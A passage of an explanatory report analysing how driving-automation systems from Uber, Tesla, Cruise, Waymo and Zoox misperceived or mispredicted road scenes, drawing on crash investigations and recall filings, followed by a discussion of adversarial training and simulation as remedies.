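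Prediction made the error worse by assigning each kind of object a typical goal. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it and that an unknown object would stay where it was, so it did not allow for any of them crossing the road. The right label would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to label and track them consistently before it could predict that they would cross. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk.

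### The one-second delay

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but nothing alerted her when the delay began.

Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If that could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. It sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The distance needed to stop is

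d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 1.2 seconds, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping at Uber's limit would have taken about 27 metres, before allowing for the gradual build-up of braking. But police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph, and most of its small loss of speed was for a right turn it had already planned.

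Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance, though a British test centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

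### The operator's attention

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, and looked down again about six seconds before the impact. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that, given the curve and the street lighting, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. A widely seen dashcam video makes the road look much darker than investigators found it to be.

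The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Uber had reduced its crew from two people to one about five months earlier, while other companies, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The design relied on the operator to respond in emergencies when the software did not, so Uber needed to know whether the operator was watching the road.

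After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. It also phased out the delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and restored the second operator. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests that the changes addressed those specific faults, but engineers who know how a crash happened can make software handle that crash without making it equally good at handling one they didn't expect.

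### Williston, May 2016

The Tesla crash with a white truck that Alcorn's team mentioned happened near Williston, Florida. A truck turned left across a highway, and a Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The truck driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver did not react. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* lists both failures as part of the probable cause and also criticises Autopilot's design, which let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

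This error probably began earlier in the chain than the one in Tempe. Tesla blamed the bright sky behind the trailer, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar screened out objects that looked like overhead signs. A trailer crossing at a right angle has almost no speed along the car's direction of travel, so it poses the same problem for radar as the overturned truck in Taiwan. It also sits high above the road with a gap underneath. If no earlier stage reports an obstacle, the car cannot track it or plan around it.

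The failure to recognise the truck only partly explains the crash. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Tesla's guidance limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways without cross traffic, but the software still worked on this highway, which had cross traffic. Uber had prevented its software from engaging outside its mapped routes. A similar restriction could have stopped Autopilot from operating on this highway, even if the camera had been no better at recognising trailers.

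### San Francisco, October 2023

A third crash shows how an error can do most of its harm after the impact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan and a driverless Cruise car were crossing a junction side by side when the Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk ahead and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

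The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It sped up while she crossed its lane because it predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. It lost continuous track of her soon after the Nissan struck her.

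She entered the car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact, when the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Braking hard, at about 9 metres per second squared, the car needed just under 4 metres to stop, which left roughly a third of a second for the brakes to respond. The investigators agreed that braking at that moment would have prevented the second impact. The software sent its braking command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

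The Cruise car braked even though it had mostly stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead and it treated unknown obstacles as possible people. It handled the loss of the pedestrian label better than Uber's car had, but it still braked too late.

The software next misclassified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run over the woman. After some collisions, Cruise's cars were supposed to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop out of traffic. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, set off again about a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its wheel then slipped against her body, triggering a fault response that stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

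Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the engineering firm Exponent blamed three errors: the car misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified them. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

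Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a person's approval before moving, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared. This is convincing because a needless wait blocks a lane, while moving with someone underneath can kill them. The city had been pressing Cruise about cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews, which may help explain why the car was designed to clear the road so quickly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and according to Cruise's statement, this was partly because the state believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

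### Braking for things that are not there

A more cautious rule might have helped in all three crashes, but it can also make a car brake for things that aren't obstacles, such as shadows or bridges. Drivers call this phantom braking. A sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers who experience phantom braking often may switch off a system that would otherwise protect them. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y.

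A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of real obstacles and each report a false one in 0.1% of checks, and that their errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree makes false alarms about 2,000 times rarer but missed obstacles about 200 times more common. A system applies a version of this rule when it discards radar returns from stationary objects unless the camera confirms them, which may have contributed to the Taiwan crash.

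If p is the probability that an obstacle is real, H is the harm of failing to brake for it and N is the harm of braking needlessly, braking is the better choice when

p > N / (N + H)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of hitting one is above about 0.1%. But real emergencies are rare, so most of its hard stops could be needless. A car that meets one emergency every 1,000 hours and has one false alarm every ten hours will brake hard about 101 times in 1,000 hours, only once with good reason, and few people would put up with that.

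Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, which was the purpose of Uber's one-second delay, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that second. Slowing gently while the system checks would often be a better compromise, because it causes little disruption if the alarm is false and shortens the stopping distance if it is real. More accurate sensing can reduce both false alarms and late reactions, whereas changing how much evidence the system requires reduces one but increases the other.

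Outside observers often struggle to tell why a car stopped. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* described two cars that had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. Phantom braking may have caused the stops, but Autopilot can also slow a car to a stop when the driver ignores its warnings, so the stops alone do not establish a perception error.

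### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

NHTSA's main investigation of perception in Tesla's cars concerns glare, fog and dust. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can pursue a recall. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether FSD can detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that six additional crashes are under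 examination.

Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, introduced software to detect degraded camera images. It started work on an update in June 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes among millions of cars are weak evidence of how often the system fails, but they show that a warning can come too late to be useful.

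On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which has 24 parts. In it, the agency asks for material about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported. The document's title doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of these crashes. A Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), adds that the agency is asking why Tesla changed its visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

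A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns about 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD in use. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks how well the system detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The violations could arise at any stage of the driving system. A car may run a red light because it misread the signal, applied a signal from another lane, or read the signal correctly but planned badly. Tesla received a partial extension in February 2026. In September, CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* described both investigations but reported no outcome for either.

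### What a supervising driver can catch

Supervision works best on errors that develop slowly and visibly. An attentive driver can correct a wrong speed limit, a drift towards the kerb or a failure to slow for a distant queue. The Tesla driver in Marcus's stop-sign example had time to take over.

Even an attentive supervisor has less time than an ordinary driver, because they must also notice that the car isn't responding. Suppose the system normally brakes for an obstacle at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, and an emergency stop achieves 9. The time between the moment when the car should have begun to slow and the last moment when hard braking can still stop it is

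window = v / (2 × 3) − v / (2 × 9)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 45 mph, the window is about 2.2 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal has 0.7 seconds to spare. At 70 mph, the window is about 3.5 seconds, but only if the driver can see the obstacle from more than 160 metres away. In fog or glare, they may not see it much sooner than the cameras do, which is why an early warning about visibility matters. Supervision cannot help with an error that arises in the last second, such as a sudden swerve towards another car.

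Drivers also pay less attention as automation improves. People are poor at monitoring systems that seldom fail, and research that the NTSB cites in its Tempe report finds that they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The crash rate is roughly

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × chance that the driver misses one

If a software update makes dangerous errors ten times rarer, but drivers then miss 20% of them instead of 2%, the roads are no safer. These figures are invented, and real drivers may not relax that much, but the example shows why a low software error rate doesn't prove that the car and driver are safe together.

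Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on attention. Some drivers still seem to defeat or outlast such checks. CNA cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The count does not measure how common this is, and some videos could be staged. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If he was right, the software failed to respond to the closure, and the attention check failed to respond to a sleeping driver who could not correct the software's error.

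## What driverless fleets got wrong from 2024 to 2026

The best public record of driverless cars' mistakes is the reports that American manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they recall vehicles over a safety defect. Most of the driverless-car reports come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week by November 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Smaller fleets have had fewer chances to fail, so their having fewer reports doesn't mean they are safer.

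"Recall" is slightly misleading here. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may drive. Waymo has often made the change before filing the recall report.

### Poles, chains and a car that stopped

The recalls of 2024 and early 2025 were mostly about single objects. On 21 May 2024, three months after the recall over the towed pickup, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a telephone pole. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and explained in its filing that the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road.

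In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone, and it had already installed better software. A hanging chain is so thin that it reflects few of a lidar's pulses, and a camera may not distinguish it from the background.

The same month, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled 270 vehicles after one collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had predicted that the car, approaching from the side, would pull out in front of it, but the car stopped. As with the towed pickup, the system detected the vehicle but mispredicted its path.

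### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm, both standardised and easy to see. In autumn 2025, reports from Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, described Waymos driving past buses despite these signals. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

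The Austin school district soon counted 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the system could now classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. That might have been the right response to an ordinary bus waiting to pull out.

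Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It found the cause in October, installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour.

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district also took part in a data-collection day with Waymo, but by mid-January it had counted at least 24 violations. Génération-NT reported that children were clearly visible in seven of the recordings. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts before the faulty release. The recall may therefore have fixed only one of several causes. NHTSA had defined the problem more broadly from the start, to include passing a bus that is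 only beginning to extend its stop arm.

One January case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

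A more cautious use of the agent's answer might have prevented this. To take invented figures, suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. If the agent answers "No", they fall to 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a 16% chance. At a 16% chance of driving through a place where a group of children cross, the car should stay where it is, since waiting does little harm.

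In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had worked. Most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools close for the summer and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it.

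### Whether to keep driving near schools

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman called the refusal indefensible, arguing that a car can always wait until the bus closes its door and turns off its signals. He wanted Waymo to treat the problem as a question of operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are meant to drive. Waymo could have taken its cars off those streets for a few hours a day without first knowing why they were failing.

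The case against the restriction depends on who would have driven the passengers instead. If they had switched to taxis whose drivers pass stopped school buses more often, children would have been no safer. Settling this requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets illegally pass the stopped school buses they encounter. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall, but the company left the figures out of its filing. Until someone publishes that comparison, Koopman has the better argument, because the restriction would have been a small burden and children were at risk.

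On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA is asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby. Even while the child was hidden, these were visible signs that one might appear.

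### Floodwater and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were apparently not enough, since CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

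Flooded roads are hard for any driver to judge, because ten centimetres of muddy water can look the same as a metre. But this car had already detected that the road might be impassable. Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind, which may be why the software slowed the car instead.

Zoox's vehicles had the more basic problem of failing to identify smoke. The company recalled more than a hundred of them for this in July 2026, after one drove into an active emergency scene, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Smoke has no fixed shape and looks a lot like harmless steam from an exhaust or a manhole, so a vehicle that braked for every plume would often stop unnecessarily.

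### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times on two days in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help the cars recognize closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work zone.

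Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and described both sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It said the cars in the Bay Area had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software was meant to recognise these zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

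Nobody was hurt, but the experience could be frightening. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May the Waymo carrying him and his fiancée sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Closed-lane incidents were happening again by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

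California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV also noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective actions for the ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars may still drive on ordinary streets.

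Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086000, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, it still had no software remedy, and the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

Compared with all of Waymo's driving, these incidents are very rare. At half a million trips a week, Waymo completed nearly 3 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so 11 incidents is about one for every 260,000 trips. But most trips never meet a closed freeway lane. The number that matters is

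failure rate = closed lanes entered / closed lanes encountered

If the fleet encountered 1,100 closed lanes in that time, it entered 1% of them, but if it encountered only 110, it entered 10%. Waymo's trip count doesn't show which rate is closer.

### Police officers and their signals

In the Interstate 280 case, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead clears for workers or debris removal. The Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder, until the police blocked that too.

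Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one. He still slowed down and stayed behind, because a police car swerving ahead of him with its lights on was obviously a signal not to overtake. He concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules. His example supports the critics of deep learning, since he did the right thing without any past examples of traffic breaks to match the situation against.

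Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car on Interstate 280 was in ordinary moving traffic, so that improvement may not have applied. Waymo hasn't explained what the car detected. The car could have made this mistake because it failed to recognise the patrol cars or because it treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

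The second November recall, 26E087000, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Other traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. This recall also covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

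The car had read the signal correctly and then failed to keep it in force. A simple rule would be:

current instruction = the officer's latest signal, or the previous instruction if the car sees no new one

This resembles the sign memory of some production cars, but an officer's signal is harder to store because it doesn't expire at a fixed location. If the officer walks away, a car that follows this rule will wait forever, so it also needs a way to detect when the instruction has ended.

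Sometimes the problem is that a driverless car is in the way. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one was in the path of emergency responders at a shooting in Austin, and that a police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped in traffic. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the power cut produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly. Remote confirmation is sensible when one car needs it, but it works badly when the same event causes hundreds of cars to request it at once.

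### Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the robotaxi launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. One day of public service is too short to establish a pattern of errors, so the investigation is a reason to watch the Cybercab but not yet evidence that it fails in the same ways as Waymo's or Zoox's cars.

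### Objects, labels and what a scene requires

A driverless car can fail to detect an object, detect it but label it wrongly, or label everything correctly but miss what the scene requires of a driver. Waymo's filings suggest that the system may also register what matters but give something else priority. The classifications in this table are judgments based on the companies' accounts, and some could change if the cars' records became public.

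| Case | What the system had registered | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone pole, 2024 | The pole, with a low damage score | Wrong label |
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Unclear | Missed or misjudged object |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A bus that the car had stopped or was stopping for | Wrong priority, after a wrong prediction |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A possible school bus with active signals | Wrong label, from a remote worker |
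| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be impassable | Wrong priority |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No closure, despite the signs | Missed signs or missed meaning |
| Bay Area lane closure, May 2026 | Unclear | Missed meaning, wrong priority or both |
| Officer at a junction, May 2026 | The officer's signal to stop | Missed meaning, once the officer was out of sight |
| Smoke, 2026 | No smoke | Missed hazard |
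| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | Probably missed meaning |

The table gives some support to the idea that the problem has moved from recognising objects to understanding situations. The earlier cases involve poles, chains and gates. The later ones mostly involve several ordinary objects that together mean a driver should stop or keep out. Cones, police cars and school buses are all common in American traffic, so Waymo must have a great many pictures of each.

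However, the shift could partly come from where the cars drive. Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways before November 2025, so it could not have had this record of freeway closures in 2024. Recalls also leave out many recognition errors. Phantom braking, for example, can injure the people inside without causing a collision or breaking a law. According to a TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury records, cited by Engadget, sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among test drivers of autonomous vehicles, and the cars were often reacting to phantom debris. Zoox's smoke recall also involved a recognition failure, and it is one of the most recent cases in the table.

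There is also no sharp line between recognising something and understanding it. Engineers can train a network to label a whole scene "construction zone", just as they train one to label a bus. If the Phoenix cars missed the closures because the ramps looked more like open ramps than like any closure in their training data, the cars were again matching by similarity, but on a scene instead of an object. The autumn school bus error could be described the same way, since a car stopped in front of a bus is often blocking it. But an explanation this flexible is hard to refute and doesn't help engineers decide what to fix.

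Waymo could test the idea directly by replaying each incident in simulation with a corrected list of objects. If a person marks every cone, sign and patrol car correctly and the simulated car still enters the closed lane, perception was not the problem. If, for example, 8 of the 11 autumn freeway incidents happened again under those conditions, at least eight would be failures of a later stage that better cameras or labels would not have prevented. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the recordings or the software.

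The cases of wrong priority don't fit the critics' explanation very well. Marcus and Davis attribute errors like these to missing knowledge of the world, but the car at the flooded road had detected the danger, and the cars in Austin had stopped for the buses. In both cases, the software had the relevant information but gave more weight to something else. Waymo's remedy for the school bus errors addressed this directly by telling the software not to prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. People might not need that instruction, though they also make a similar error when they drive into floodwater they have seen.

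### Cummings's hypothesis about end-to-end learning

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has suggested that Waymo's school bus failures may come from a shift towards end-to-end learning. As Génération-NT summarises the concern, imitating people can make a car drive more naturally, but it can also introduce risks in situations where an explicit safety rule should always take priority. The school bus law is simple, but many human drivers break it, so a system that learned from ordinary traffic could learn to break it too.

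Waymo says it does not rely on a single end-to-end system, which it considers risky. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes the company's argument that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a car can't refresh the page when that happens. Waymo once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green, but has gradually moved away from that design. In December 2025, it described a system whose parts train together but still pass explicit information about objects and roads from one to the next. That design lies between separate modules and a fully end-to-end network, so Cummings could be partly right even if Waymo's description is accurate.

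The school bus filing supports one part of Cummings's hypothesis. The cars had the feature for yielding to priority vehicles before August 2025, and Waymo says the error appeared only when it changed its prediction method. The new software therefore made the cars worse at something they already did. If the new method relied more on learned behaviour than the old one, that would be the mechanism she proposes, but Waymo didn't say what it changed.

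The rest of the filing is harder to reconcile with a purely end-to-end system. Waymo's engineers identified a prediction, a conclusion that the car was in the way, and a feature that made it move, each of which would have been hard to isolate in a single end-to-end network. They could then change which consideration took priority. Imitation of lawbreaking drivers also doesn't explain the 12 January case, in which the Waymo stopped before anyone else and drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer.

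The filings on floods and freeways mention priorities and recognition, but don't explain how the software acquired either. A bad priority can come from engineers' code or from a network's training. To test Cummings's hypothesis, Waymo could run the software from before and after the August release on the same recorded school bus encounters, changing only the prediction method. It could also report how much of that method the software had learned from human driving.

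## Methods for making perception more robust

Engineers have several methods for addressing the failures described so far. Each applies to a different part of the system, from sensors to brakes, so a method that largely solves one problem may do nothing for another.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it is learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for weights that keep the error small after the worst permitted change to each picture:

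min over w of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

For each picture x with correct label y, the procedure works out which way to move every colour value to raise the error L, then takes several small steps in that direction. Together these steps make up the attacker's change δ, which may not move any colour value by more than ε. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the error on the altered picture. Several of the methods compared in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) take ten of these steps per picture, so training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

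Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that attacks every entry in the same way. The most robust networks scored as follows:

| Test | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
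| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps out of 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps out of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Ordinary networks usually get almost nothing right under these attacks, so 62% on ImageNet is a large gain. The newest entry in the ranking is from 2024, so better networks may exist now.

Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary networks have different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

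Whether robustness to attacks is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how common attacks are. If the best ordinary ImageNet network fails on every attacked picture, the most robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 16% of the pictures. Attacks on real roads are surely far rarer than that. A car maker might still accept the lower accuracy for a few critical objects such as stop signs, where an attack could kill someone, but accepting it for the whole perception system would be strange.

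The protection also covers only the changes engineers allowed for. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, and turning a bus on its side changes nearly all of them, so neither stays within the limit of four steps out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks with several ways of measuring the size of a change, and reports worst-case failures that using only one measure would miss. Engineers can add sticker-like patches to the training attacks, but they have to anticipate each type of attack. Longer training doesn't reliably help either. Accuracy under attack on new pictures often peaks partway through training and then falls, a problem called robust overfitting.

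### Collecting and generating rare cases

Developers can also train and test on more of the situations that cause errors. The difficulty is the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If a situation comes up once every N miles on average, the chance that a fleet never meets it in M miles is about

e^(−M/N)

Waymo (2026) said in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A situation that arises on average once every 200 million miles has about a 37% chance of not occurring in that distance. If there are 1,000 different situations this rare, the fleet has probably never encountered about 370 of them, yet it encounters one of the 1,000 every 200,000 miles on average.

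Simulation can supply cases that the fleet has not recorded. Older simulators often replay or reconstruct real drives, which works badly when the simulated car does something different, because no camera recorded the view from its new position. A learned world model instead generates what the sensors would record next:

next sensor data = g(sensor data so far, the car's actions, a description of the scene)

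The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, change the road layout and the positions of other road users, or use text prompts to request different weather or an entirely new scene. They can also turn dashcam footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

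The announcement contains no measurement of how much the simulations improved the cars' driving. It shows a convincing simulation of a flooded street, but that isn't evidence that a car will respond correctly to a flood. Two months later, a real Waymo drove into a flooded road. This doesn't prove the simulations were useless, since Waymo did not say whether it had trained its cars on them, and the car had detected the water anyway.

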